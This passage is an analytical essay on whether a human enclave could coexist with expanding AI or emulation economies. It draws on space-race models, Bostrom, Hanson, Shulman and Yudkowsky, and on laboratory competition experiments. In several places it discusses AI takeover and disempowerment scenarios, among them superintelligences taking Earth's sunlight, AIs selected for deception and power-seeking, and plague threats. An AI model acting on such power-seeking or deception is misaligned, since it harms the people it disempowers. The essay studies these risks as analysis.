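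The comparison with retirees is better than it first looks because Hanson's ems also retire. They lose their flexibility after a few centuries of experience, and often retire by running very slowly on cheap hardware. Workers today protect pensions partly because they expect to grow old. No em expects to become a biological human, but an em who planned to retire this way would want the law to protect slow savers, and humans would be slow savers too. An AI that never aged or retired would not have this reason.

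The speed of ems also works against human owners. A typical em in Hanson's scenario runs a thousand times faster than a person, so an 80-year human life would span 80,000 years of em experience. Hanson says that instability in em civilisation would limit how long slow retirees could expect to live. A human investor would have to trust institutions to last, in em experience, many times the length of recorded history.

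His argument about short and tall people is less reassuring for an enclave than for humans living among ems. He notes that violence is more common between groups separated by geography or culture, so he advises letting uploads live and work alongside everyone else. An enclave deliberately separates itself. The line between humans and machines may also be easier to draw than the line between short and tall people, so ems could take everything biological humans owned while making it clear that no em's property was at risk.

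*Superintelligence 18*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, argues that humans would do well if they held some capital, did not lose too much of it to theft or clever manoeuvres, and did not multiply too fast. It therefore calls it fairly unlikely that most humans would become poor rentiers, as Bostrom had suggested they might, barely living on their savings or state support and unable to afford medicines and other luxuries. The enclave can control its own birth rate, but its losses to theft and clever manoeuvres depend partly on outsiders.

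*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without any coup or robbery. Economies and states serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that got its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, and those companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Each loss of influence would make the next harder to prevent. Carlsmith thinks this worry is best understood as the possibility that holding human values may be a competitive disadvantage, even if engineers can make AI do what people want.

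Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, made a similar case against relying on wealth in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, also from 2025. He compared human owners to Europe's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial age with enormous wealth but lost influence to merchants and industrialists. An owner who leaves every decision to a manager can come to depend on that manager, particularly if the manager is much cleverer. The aristocrats' decline took generations, and many of their descendants remained comfortable, so the comparison supports the claim that owners would lose power more strongly than the claim that they would not survive.

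Honest courts might still fail to protect human owners from contracts they do not understand. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the forum version of Yudkowsky's essay, asks whether we could respect property rights for dogs. Even if the law recognised a dog's title to a house, nobody could easily confirm that the dog had understood a contract to sell it. Human owners could face the same difficulty with much more intelligent traders, and might lose everything through sales they had freely agreed to.

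The optimists and pessimists disagree mainly about why property is secure. If it is secure because everyone relies on the same rules, a minority of idle owners could keep their property for a long time. But if it depends on owners having votes, skills or soldiers that others need, it could become insecure quite soon after AI replaced all three. Both reasons probably apply today, so we can't infer much from the present security of shareholders and pensioners about which would matter more later. AI agents loyal to the enclave would help in either case, because they could read contracts, watch other managers and be useful enough that outsiders would want the enclave's goodwill.

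### What outsiders would give up by sparing Earth

If property rights failed, people would depend on outsiders having little reason to take what they had. For Earth, the cost of restraint is easy to estimate. A planet of radius *R* at distance *d* from the Sun catches

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

of its light. With *R* at 6,400 kilometres and *d* at 150 million, this is about one part in 2.2 billion. A Dyson swarm that let this much light through would lose almost nothing.

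The share of the Sun's output that the builders give up could be larger or smaller. Earth moves, so the swarm's collectors would have to keep steering out of its way. If the builders instead left a permanent gap all the way round Earth's orbital plane, they would lose at least one part in about 23,000 of the Sun's output. Keeping people alive without the rest of the biosphere would take far less energy. Yudkowsky notes that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, which is one part in nearly 500 trillion of the Sun's output.

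Outsiders may want the Sun's mass as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains most of the mass within four light years and that this mass could be useful for making computers. An economy confined to the solar system would give up nearly everything it could build if it left the Sun intact, while a galaxy-spanning economy would give up one star in more than a hundred billion.

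Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences that care nothing for people would not spare Earth just because they would lose little by doing so. One part in 2.2 billion of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, but he will not give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. The stranger could offer him a biscuit for $77, but he can buy biscuits for less elsewhere. People could keep their sunlight through trade only if they used it to make something that superintelligences valued more than whatever the superintelligences could make with the same light.

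He also doesn't expect superintelligences to be content with a small part of the Sun's output. If an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build a more ambitious one. Even if most superintelligences were content with little, a single one that wanted all the sunlight could take Earth's share unless something stopped it.

Several commenters thought the Arnault comparison was unfair. He has given roughly $100 million to charity, about 0.1% of his wealth, so he does spend money on other people. Humans would also be asking to keep something they already had. One commenter suggested imagining that Arnault had taken over your tiny company and built it into a fortune, and that you then asked him for your old income of $77 a year. Most people would expect him to pay. Others answered that superintelligences might have countless possible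 causes and no particular reason to choose humans.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that an AI might care slightly about the wishes of weaker beings that already exist, and that this could be enough because sparing humans would take so few resources. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, has made a similar argument and added that an AI might spare people as part of a trade. It might expect to meet other civilisations that would give it something in return for keeping humans alive, or that would be reluctant to deal with an AI that had killed its makers. Yudkowsky's point about the biscuit would not apply, because another civilisation would be compensating the AI. But nobody knows whether such trading partners exist.

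A superintelligence that cared slightly about people might still not preserve Earth. Suppose it devotes one trillionth of its income to human welfare. If it owns only the Sun's output, that share is about 380 trillion watts, which is hundreds of times the power all human bodies use but only about 1/450 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. People might survive in habitats that use little energy while machines used the planet for something else. If the superintelligence controlled about 450 stars like the Sun, the same share would equal all of Earth's sunlight. To leave the Sun intact on that budget, it would need a trillion such stars, which is several galaxies' worth.

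Earth would therefore be in most danger early on, when its sunlight and minerals made up a noticeable part of everything the rival could reach. Energy is also worth more to the rival then. One commenter noted that the rival could use extra power to send probes out sooner and claim star systems that would otherwise drift out of reach as the universe expands. The rival could lose far more than one part in 2.2 billion by waiting even briefly for Earth's sake.

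## Models of the race for unclaimed star systems

A rival might resent even a short delay for Earth's sake because nobody owns the other stars yet, and in most models of space settlement each star goes to whoever reaches it first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists races to grab resources beyond Earth among the challenges that rapid progress in AI could bring. An enclave could stay out of such a race, but how much it would lose by doing so depends on how the racers behave and what they leave behind.

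### Hanson's wildfire

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models settlers who travel between "oases", such as stars, across nearly empty space. A seed that lands at an oasis grows into a colony and launches more seeds, most of which break down or hit something on the way. Hanson assumes that settlers want different things, that nobody can make distant colonies behave alike, and that technology has stopped improving. He also assumes that the first seed to land keeps the oasis, since it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim to an empty star against ships moving at near light speed.

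The average number of a colony's seeds that survive the journey is

G = R(s) / (C × A)

where R(s) is what the colony has available for launching after *s* years of growth, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number that must set out for one to arrive. If G were above 1 at the front, some colonies could launch a little earlier, pull ahead and still keep up their numbers. They would then be the new front. This stops only when G falls to 1, so at a stable front each colony has one surviving seed on average, whether it launches ten or ten trillion.

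Suppose that colonies at the front grow for 50 years and then launch 1,000 seeds at half the speed of light towards oases 100 light years away, and that on average one seed arrives. Each generation takes 250 years, so the front moves at 40% of light speed. Another lineage spends a tenth of its resources on music and parks. It can launch only 900 seeds per colony, of which an average of 0.9 arrive, so it would shrink by 99% in 44 generations. To maintain its numbers, it must grow for longer before launching, by about nine months if its resources grow by 15% a year. After 1,000 hops, roughly the width of the Milky Way, the lineage is about 750 years late and 300 light years behind the front, and others have already taken the best stars.

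In this model, selection produces locust-like behaviour at the front even if nobody starts out behaving that way, because anyone who spends resources on something other than speed falls behind.

Bad luck also makes colonists fall behind. If they keep their ancestors' preferences, they use whatever they have to chase the front and ignore resources that would support only slow growth. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling, leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched and occasionally misses a sapling. He thought our solar system might be such a sapling, in a region that aliens passed through long ago. But he admitted that he had barely considered slower waves of settlers with different preferences, or property rights between colonies.

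Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, gave more attention to those who stay. A lineage can occasionally leave a few colonists at an oasis far behind the front and still remain competitive for a long time. Selection against this is weak, so some lineages will probably do it. The colonists who stay can then develop their oasis and send seeds to deserted neighbours, until a region that would otherwise have been dead is full of life. Competition at the front has hardly shaped these colonists, so their way of life is hard to predict and could even include a love of music.

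This more hopeful version assumes that even a moderately developed oasis would take more resources to conquer than it would yield, which depends on the physics of attack and defence. Hanson claimed only that the whole forecast had at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. If he is right, the space behind the front goes to lineages that once had members at the front, and an enclave that never sent anyone to the front would have no share in it.

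### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman replied to Hanson's 1998 paper by imagining two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding into an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians, who resemble Bostrom's eudaemonic agents, want to fill star systems with people leading happy, interesting lives. The Locusts want only to expand. Shulman argued that the two would compete almost exactly equally, because the Eudaimonians could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant reachable galaxies, and only then start spending resources on good lives.

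Carrying their values with them would barely slow the Eudaimonians. A self-replicating probe needs an AI to run it, star maps and a library of technology, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to create good lives later might add one part in a billion to this. The probe could even carry a simple order to obey further messages travelling behind the front. Its engines, fuel, shielding and factories might outweigh its data storage by orders of magnitude, so Shulman put the loss of speed at about one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be about 0.01 light years behind, or less than four days late at near light speed. Chance differences in the spacing of stars or in collisions would affect the race far more.

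Cosmic expansion is carrying distant galaxies away from us, so probes can only ever reach those within a few billion light years. The Locusts would run out of galaxies to claim long before this gap gave them an important advantage. In an endless universe with no such limit, the gap would eventually decide the race. If the two civilisations started ten light years apart, the faster probes would have surrounded the slower ones after a trillion trillion light years of travel and taken nearly everything beyond.

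Shulman expected both sides to burn some resources for speed. A Eudaimonian would sacrifice an early star system if doing so won many more for good lives later. As the universe filled up, extra speed would gain less and less, so Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last systems they reached, while the Locusts would go on burning theirs.

Hanson agreed in a comment that this could work if the Eudaimonians controlled a large part of the initial front. They would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use each oasis for their own purposes only once it had fallen too far behind the front to affect the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. A commenter replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human that patient.

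Another commenter had three doubts. The probes' goals might mutate, and versions that never paused to create good lives might spread along the front. Captured stars might be so hard to defend that their owners had to spend everything on weapons. And people might not bother to build probes that do good without benefiting them personally.

Shulman had already argued that computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors, so mutation should be much rarer than in living things. He also thought it would be easier to raise support for probes that promised defence, scientific information or other benefits than for Locusts. His argument about defence was more limited. He noted that interstellar distances are large, and that owners who could not hold a star for trillions of years could at least use its resources quickly.

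The estimate of one part in a trillion includes only the resources needed to carry values, not those spent acting on them during the race. Hanson's music lovers fall behind because they spend resources at every stop. An enclave spends resources on human values now, so it cannot behave like a Eudaimonian probe. But it could build and launch such probes while its own people carried on as before.

### Fewer stops and bigger budgets

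Hanson's selection effect needs many generations of colonies, but there might not be that many generations. Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilisation spread around its own star could launch probes to the whole reachable universe with modest amounts of energy and resources. The Sun would supply the energy in about six hours. Probes that fly directly to another galaxy skip thousands of the stops at which Hanson's colonists compete.

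Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, asked how much such a civilisation could gain by burning more. If it turns a fraction *f* of its mass into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them, their speed is

v = c √(1 − f²)

where *c* is the speed of light. Burning 40% of the mass gives 80% of light speed. Burning 90% gives 99.5%, and burning 99% gives 99.995%. A locust willing to burn nearly everything therefore gains very little over someone who burns most of it, and collisions with dust might stop both from going so fast. At lower speeds the gains are much larger. *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours* puts the number of reachable galaxies at 116 million for probes at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 4.13 billion at 99%.

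Sandberg finds that when two groups start at the same time and can see each other's plans, the richer one wins everything. It copies the poorer group's launches and uses its extra resources to make its own probes faster. The poorer group's best hope is to surprise the richer one, perhaps by launching secretly or concentrating on a few targets.

A group can also become richer on the way. In one example, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads for a destination 200 light years away at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. Its competitor can reach only 55% of light speed and would take 361 years. But if the competitor first collects resources from nearby stars, it can travel faster and arrive after 214 years in all. It wins only if it collects for between 7 and 40 years. An enclave that left nearby stars to others would also give up the means to compete for distant ones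 later.

The enclave might still have time to think before deciding. Over a billion light years, a speed gain of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. People could spend a decade arguing about what to do with the universe without falling behind if their technology was still adding that much speed each year. Once it stopped improving, an equally rich rival that had launched earlier would reach every contested star first.

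Sandberg does not expect settlement to waste a significant share of all resources. He worries more about a lack of good ground rules, because nobody can enforce rules once the settlers are out of reach.

### When copying a rival does not work

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption applies Shulman's reasoning to competition in general. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an AI with other values controls 1%. The people could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group could use the AI's methods. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, leaving people with 99% of the total. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor. He adds that the influence must be flexible, since people do not yet know what they will want to do with it.

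The assumption does not mean that people can wait to see each move before copying it. One reader noted that they could learn the winning strategy too late to use it. The assumption also gives little reason for optimism about an enclave that refuses to expand, because that enclave has chosen not to copy its rival's most important move.

Carlsmith thinks people discussing competition often confuse races against locusts, who would refuse any bargain, with races that everyone would rather slow down. In the second kind, two civilisations might burn galaxies only because each is afraid of falling behind. If Hanson's model is right, such a race could turn into a race between locusts. Settlers who would welcome a slower race might have descendants at the front who would not, so any agreement would need to come early.

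Carlsmith also lists ways good values could be a handicap even when people have AI that serves them faithfully. Several matter much less to an enclave that stays at home. The enclave is not racing locusts, which may gain speed by burning galaxies, though it would have to worry if they put the same effort into weapons. The most competitive way to expand might involve exploitation or tyranny, which people who aren't expanding have less reason to consider. Refusing to lie or steal is a small handicap for people who aren't trying to take anything, although it might hamper their spies and negotiators. An enclave that isn't launching probes can also stop to reflect without losing a race to launch them.

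The enclave would still have other handicaps, and some would be worse. Christiano points out that an AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten people with an engineered plague, and people would have no equivalent threat to make in return. If they all lived around one star, a single attack might reach everyone. Persuasion is also a danger inside the enclave, especially if some values spread more easily than others. People could protect themselves by avoiding outsiders, but many would hate to live that way. The enclave must also spend resources on preventing value drift, while a rival that does not care what its successors want does not have to. However, monitoring one star system would be easier than monitoring thousands separated by years of travel.

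A commenter on Carlsmith's talk raised the possibility of vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. If somebody with few resources could set it off, the enclave's defences would be useless against it, and the enclave would have to rely on outsiders to police the rest of the galaxy.

### The race for the Sun

A race to control the Sun's energy might come long before any race for other stars. An essay on space governance divides the competition for humanity's future into three stages, for control of the Earth, then the Sun, then the galaxy. Its author guesses that the first stage will settle about 70% of the long-term outcome and the second about 30%, leaving almost nothing for the third. Whoever controlled the Sun's energy could launch much faster probes than anyone else, and might stop others from leaving the solar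 system.

The essay starts from Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for a Dyson swarm. Machines dismantle Mercury and turn it into solar collectors, which power more mining and so more collectors. The mining takes 31 years, but 99% of the material comes out in the last four. The essay proposes using asteroids instead and estimates that a complete swarm would take 20 to 60 years. In the essay's model, a small head start leaves the first mover with about five times as much energy as the second after some 36 years. If output grows a hundredfold in the last four years, as the Mercury plan implies, a head start of about 17 months would produce that lead.

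Catching up would quickly become very expensive. The author calculates that the first mover's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years. A competitor that discovered a $500 million project at that point would have to invest $40 billion to match it. The first mover might avoid attention by posing as an asteroid-mining company, though the author is only about 20% sure that this could work, and not for long. Competitors could also shade each other's collectors by building closer to the Sun, and might keep moving closer until the collectors overheated or melted.

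Readers disagreed with much of this. One asked where the figures of 20 and 60 years came from, and the author conceded that they were a subjective judgement based partly on unpublished modelling. Another commenter thought the swarm might take far less time, because a mining colony of a billion kilograms that doubled every month would reach the mass of Mercury in less than four years. But the same commenter doubted that anyone would get a year's head start, because every faction with the technology would know how much it would lose by delaying.

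Another commenter suspected that growth on Earth could produce a decisive winner before anyone built a swarm. Yet another argued that developing the technology quickly would take a research effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be hard to hide. The difficulty of sending power across the solar system and shielding machinery from radiation also made a permanent monopoly seem less likely.

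If all the competitors start at about the same time, the fivefold lead disappears and several of them might share the Sun. An enclave that never started would still get only what the others chose to leave.

### What an enclave gives up by staying at home

An enclave on Earth that left the rest of the solar system to others would keep receiving sunlight only if they allowed it. To control its supply, it would have to secure the space between Earth and the Sun, or collect enough energy elsewhere. It might therefore need to expand a little just to keep Earth.

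An enclave that held a whole star system would be in a better position. In Hanson's model, seeds look for empty oases, and one that lands at an occupied oasis has wasted its journey, so colonizers at the front would have good reason to pass the enclave by. Sandberg also treats resources as safe once somebody has claimed them. Both models assume this security rather than prove it, but neither gives reason to think an enclave would lose its home just because it stopped expanding.

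An enclave that stayed out of the race would lose the chance to claim other star systems. A front moving at a tenth of the speed of light would reach the nearest star in just over 40 years and pass every star within 100 light years in a thousand years. If the enclave's descendants later wanted another star, they would have to overtake a front that was already far away or buy a star from its owner. They might eventually need one, because the Sun will swell into a red giant in about five billion years. By then, the rest of the galaxy could have had owners for almost as long.

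The enclave could prepare for this without competing for every star system. Small red dwarfs burn for trillions of years, and a few early probes could claim several nearby. The probes would need to leave before the rival's or travel faster, and then hold the stars until people from the enclave wanted to move there.

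## Evolutionary theory and laboratory competition

An enclave that held the Sun and a few red dwarfs would still have faster-growing neighbours. For about ninety years, biologists have run experiments in which faster and slower growers share one place, and the slower kind does not always die out. These experiments also bear on what the neighbours would be like after long competition, which matters because a rival that had kept some affection or curiosity would be easier to live beside than one that only consumed and spread.

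### Gause's tubes

In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause grew three species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in tubes of liquid that contained bacteria and yeast. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* describes the results. Each species reached a stable population when it grew alone. *P. caudatum* died out when it shared a tube with *P. aurelia*, because both fed mainly on floating bacteria. *P. caudatum* survived beside *P. bursaria*, which fed mainly on yeast. Ecologists now speak of competitive exclusion, the principle that two species cannot live indefinitely on the same limiting resource in the same way.

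Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, concluded that, surprisingly, *P. caudatum* increased faster, while *P. aurelia* better withstood the waste that builds up as a population grows. Speed of growth may well decide who gets the unclaimed stars, but the ability to endure crowded conditions could matter more once the galaxy is full.

The standard equations of competition agree. For two types with populations N₁ and N₂, the first changes at the rate

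dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ (1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂) / K₁)

where r₁ is its growth rate when it has plenty of room, K₁ is the most its surroundings can support, and a₁₂ is how much of that room each member of the other type takes up. If the other type has already filled its own surroundings, the first can still recover from small numbers as long as a₁₂K₂ is less than K₁. Neither growth rate appears in that condition.

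Suppose an enclave's territory can support 100 units of wealth and its rival's can support 10,000. If each unit of rival wealth reduces the amount the enclave can support by 0.005 units, the enclave shrinks to half its size and stays there. If the reduction is 0.01 units, the enclave disappears. Once the rival reaches a million units, the enclave survives only if the reduction is below 0.0001. Partial protection therefore has to improve as the outside economy grows, while complete protection works against a rival of any size.

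Species usually avoid exclusion by using different resources. *Metabolic ecology of microbiomes* uses the plant ecologist David Tilman's work to explain that microbes can coexist if each is best suited to a different nutrient. This is discouraging for an enclave, because people and machines would both depend on starlight and need much of the same matter. The enclave would be in the same position as *P. caudatum* competing with *P. aurelia*, unless it could live on something its neighbours had little use for.

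### Living on what the winner leaves

In the laboratory, weaker strains often live on what stronger ones leave behind. Since 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski and his successors have kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in flasks, moving about 1% of each to fresh liquid every day. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* (Ascensao, Wetmore and colleagues, 2023) reports that in nine of the twelve, two lineages lived side by side for tens of thousands of generations, even though a little glucose was the only food the researchers meant to provide. In the best-studied flask, one lineage grows faster on glucose and gives off acetate. The other specialises in eating the acetate and surviving after the glucose runs out. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* notes that this pair lasted more than 14,000 generations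 without a third strain replacing both.

The acetate-eaters benefit from negative frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does better when it is rare. While they are few, each has plenty of acetate. Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, competed pairs of strains at starting shares from about 1% to 99%. In roughly 80% of the pairs, a strain's advantage depended on its share, usually shrinking as the strain became more common. One reason is that a fast-growing majority uses up the sugar sooner, leaving less time for its lead to build. If a strain grows 10% faster than its competitor, this effect makes its daily gain about 9% smaller when it is in the majority.

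A gain that is 9% smaller still favors the stronger strain. Both strains can persist only if the advantage changes sign, which happened in only two of the pairs. In the others, the weaker strain was still being lost, though simulations suggested that frequency dependence typically delayed its loss by hundreds of generations. Being small might delay an enclave's loss in the same way, but the enclave would be safe only if the advantage actually changed sign.

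Even long-lasting coexistence can end. In one of Lenski's flasks, a strain evolved around generation 31,000 that could feed on the citrate in the liquid, which no earlier strain had been able to use. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* describes how stronger citrate-eaters had made the population several times larger by generation 33,000, while some bacteria without the ability survived. They lived on glucose and on molecules that the citrate-eaters released. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, report that the bacteria that couldn't use citrate died out after more than 10,000 generations of coexistence.

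*Beware batch culture* distinguishes ecological stability, in which two types can coexist as they are now, from evolutionary stability, in which they can coexist however they evolve. In its model, two lineages moved into constant conditions coexisted for hundreds of generations, until a single improved mutant swept through and ended the coexistence. So if an enclave lived on what its neighbours left over, a long peace would be weak evidence about its future, since the neighbours might at any time invent a use for those leftovers. It would be stronger evidence if technology had already stopped improving.

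### Patches, neighbours and distance

A weaker type can also survive because some of its competitors cannot reach it. In 2002 biologists at Stanford and Yale tested this with three strains of *E. coli*. The first made a toxin, the second was sensitive to it, and the third was resistant. The toxin-makers killed the sensitive cells. The sensitive cells outgrew the resistant ones because resistance slowed growth, and the resistant cells outgrew the toxin-makers because carrying the toxin slowed growth even more. Each strain could therefore beat one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors.

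The biologists grew the strains on plates. Every day they pressed each plate onto sterile velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which carried over the pattern of colonies. After a week, or about 66 generations, all three strains were still abundant. In shaken flasks, where every cell could meet every other, only the resistant strain remained at detectable levels. To check that the liquid was not the cause, the team kept a third set on plates but scrambled the pattern by pressing each plate onto the velvet several times at different angles. Again only the resistant strain lasted.

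This result offers an enclave only limited reassurance, because the patches on the undisturbed plates moved. Toxin-makers advanced into sensitive patches, and resistant cells advanced into the toxin-makers' patches. Each strain survived, but no particular patch was safe. The same process might preserve human values somewhere in the galaxy, among settlers who kept moving into space that others had lost, without preserving any one homeland.

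The bacteria also depended on each strain being able to beat another. Carlsmith thinks competition in general has such loops, and gives the example of a shark that beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. An enclave that could beat nobody would have no place in the loop, though it might find protectors. Quanta Magazine's *Biodiversity May Thrive Through Games of Rock-Paper-Scissors* (2020) reports one researcher's comparison to a gladiator fight, in which a poor fighter would lose any duel but might outlast a hundred opponents by allying with a stronger one.

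Distance would at least limit how many rivals the enclave had to face at once. Only about a dozen stars lie within ten light years of the Sun. If only near neighbours could arrive in force, K₂ in the competition equation would be their wealth rather than the whole galaxy's, and the enclave could tolerate a much more porous border.

How far attackers can travel in the time one contest takes determines whether the galaxy behaves more like a plate or a shaken flask. *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games* (Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey, 2007) modelled three such types as mobile and found that they coexist when movement is limited, but that too much movement destroys the balance. A ship at a tenth of light speed would take decades to reach even the nearest star, which is long enough for a defender to rebuild several times. Messages travel ten times faster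 and take far less energy to send. Attacks might therefore stay local, as on a plate, while ideas mix widely, as in a flask, so distance would protect the enclave better against attack than against conversion.

Arriving first helps too. *Experimental evaluation of ecological principles* describes mice whose gut bacteria the researchers controlled. When two strains of *Akkermansia muciniphila* arrived one after the other, the first persisted and kept the second out. But the researchers could use antibiotics to replace an established strain with another of their choice. An enclave that already held its star would have the first strain's advantage until a disaster dislodged the enclave.

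### What selection might strip from the rivals

The best-known laboratory example of competition destroying the things that compete is an experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman in the 1960s. He put the RNA of a virus in a test tube with raw materials and the enzyme that copies it, moved some of the product to a fresh tube, and repeated the process. Shorter strands were quicker to copy, so they took over. After 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,217 units to 218, according to *Viruses and Evolution*. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* adds that it had lost all three of its genes but kept the site the enzyme recognises.

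In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala fears that the same could happen to people. He argues that we tell stories, enjoy company and remain distinct individuals because our bodies and surroundings leave us little choice. Technology may remove those constraints by letting minds merge, rewrite their own desires or copy only the best workers. Those who then discard whatever they no longer need could outcompete everyone else.

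One weakness of the comparison is that Spiegelman supplied the enzyme. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that his strands did not copy themselves, so they could lose every gene and still be copied. In later experiments with the same enzyme, the RNA had to carry the gene for the enzyme's essential part. Defective strands without the gene soon appeared and lived as parasites, using enzyme that the other strands made. The researchers stopped the parasites from taking over by keeping the mixture in tiny droplets of water in oil. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* reports that hosts and parasites then diversified together, and *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* reports that a single type of RNA gave rise to a network of types.

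Selection strips away abilities that the surroundings already supply. A galactic economy would have no outside source of engineers, judges or repair crews, so its members would have to keep the abilities those jobs need. That is some reason to expect the enclave's rivals to be complex, but not to expect them to enjoy anything. Bostrom's two scenarios already allowed for great complexity with little or nothing of value in it.

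Alexander returned to this subject in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), whose title comes from Bostrom's description of a rich society without conscious beings as "a Disneyland with no children". He expects harsh competition among minds that can edit themselves to remove love, family, art and hobbies. A few agents might put some principle ahead of profit for the first million years, but he expects none to be left after that. His one faint hope is that such an economy would follow rules so strict that they amounted to a new kind of physics, in which patterns might form, reproduce and eventually think. He labelled this half of the essay "total crackpottery". Even if this happened, it would be little use to an enclave, because the new creatures might not notice the enclave, just as we don't notice individual electrons.

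In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that companies and armies under competitive pressure will adopt whichever AI systems gain the most for them, even if nobody intends the consequences. He expects those systems to be good at deceiving others and gaining power. He also argues that species which are altruistic towards other species usually lose to selfish ones. A rival that went out of its way to spare an enclave would be showing that kind of altruism, but this would take such a small share of a galaxy-sized economy's resources that selection against doing so might be weak.

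### Emulations that accept deletion

Selection might also favour groups of related emulations whose members willingly die for the group's aims, which most people would find chilling. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes such groups. Suppose an emulated programmer is at her best for an hour after breakfast. Her owners save her state then. For each short task, they start a copy from the saved state, let it work and delete it. The group might get several times as much work from the same hardware, since no copy gets tired or bored. The group could also test new teaching methods or changes to the brain on millions of copies, keep the best copies and delete the others.

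An emulation that wanted to keep living would resist deletion and so earn less. If competition had driven wages down to the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let the self-sacrificing groups outbid everyone else for computers. Shulman does not think such workers would be hard to find. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, and someone who believes this may not see deletion as death.

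These superorganisms would be hard to deter with threats of mass killing. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a first strike but certain to lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. For a nation of self-concerned individuals, striking first would be a catastrophe. A superorganism could restore its losses from saved copies as soon as it had built new hardware, so its members would consider the deaths no worse than ordinary deletion. An enclave would therefore do better to threaten the hardware, energy supplies and saved copies, which a superorganism would still hate to lose.

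The enclave could use part of the method if its people were willing to accept it. Copies that return to a saved state after each short period of work never have time to change their loyalties. Shulman suggests staffing a police force or army this way, and notes that such a force could defend a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent.

### Can competition produce values worth having?

Beren Millidge thinks Alexander has misread what competition does. In a December 2025 talk, he pointed out that plankton compete fiercely for light in nearly uniform water, yet no single perfect type has replaced the rest. He argued that human values came from a similar struggle. Cooperative groups beat individuals who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. Play and curiosity help animals explore, while anger and envy drive them to punish cheats and resist anyone who grows too strong.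 Cultures later turned these drives into ideas such as duty, honour and justice. If competition produced these values once, a society of competing AIs might develop something similar.

He also thinks creatures freed from competition drift, mostly towards things nobody values. That would be a problem for an enclave, whose purpose is to let its people do what competition would select against.

Millidge lists six conditions for cooperative values to evolve. The parties must have roughly equal power, be able to gain from each other, and face a real risk of cheating that their morals can guard against. They must also remember past dealings, communicate well, and lack the computing power to work out each time whether cheating would benefit them. This last condition explains why people have rules at all, since following a rule like "do not steal" takes much less calculation than judging every case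 separately.

Rivals might meet most of these conditions among themselves, but an enclave and a galaxy-spanning economy clearly don't have equal power. Millidge notes that an agent stronger than any other may still be weaker than all the others combined, so a coalition could restrain a bully, and the enclave might belong to one. Bostrom also considered coalitions, and saw no reason why a general war over resources should put all the eudaemonic agents on one side and all their competitors on the other. If inspecting minds could prove that they had permanently committed themselves to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents might bargain their way into the winning one and be permanently safe. They would have the best chance of good terms before the outcome was clear, when the coalitions still needed members.

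Neighbours at different stars can deal with each other repeatedly, but slowly. Suppose each gains 3 from a round in which both keep a bargain and 1 from a round in which neither does, while one who cheats a trusting partner gains 5. If one act of cheating ends all cooperation, keeping the bargain is the better choice only when a gain in the next round is worth at least half as much as the same gain now. A message to the nearest star and its reply take over eight years. To a rival that can reinvest at 10% a year, a gain eight years away is worth 47% of the same gain today, so it cheats. At 1% a year the figure is 92%, so it keeps the bargain. Distant neighbours would therefore have most reason to cheat while they were growing fast, and might become more trustworthy after growth had slowed.

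A very capable rival might also do without rules and rob the enclave once it calculated that this was safe. Even if rivals cooperated with each other, they would not have to include people. One reader of the forum version of Millidge's talk compared AI coalitions to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, but which he did not care about for their own sake. Another pointed to how humans, who cooperate well with each other, have treated other animals.

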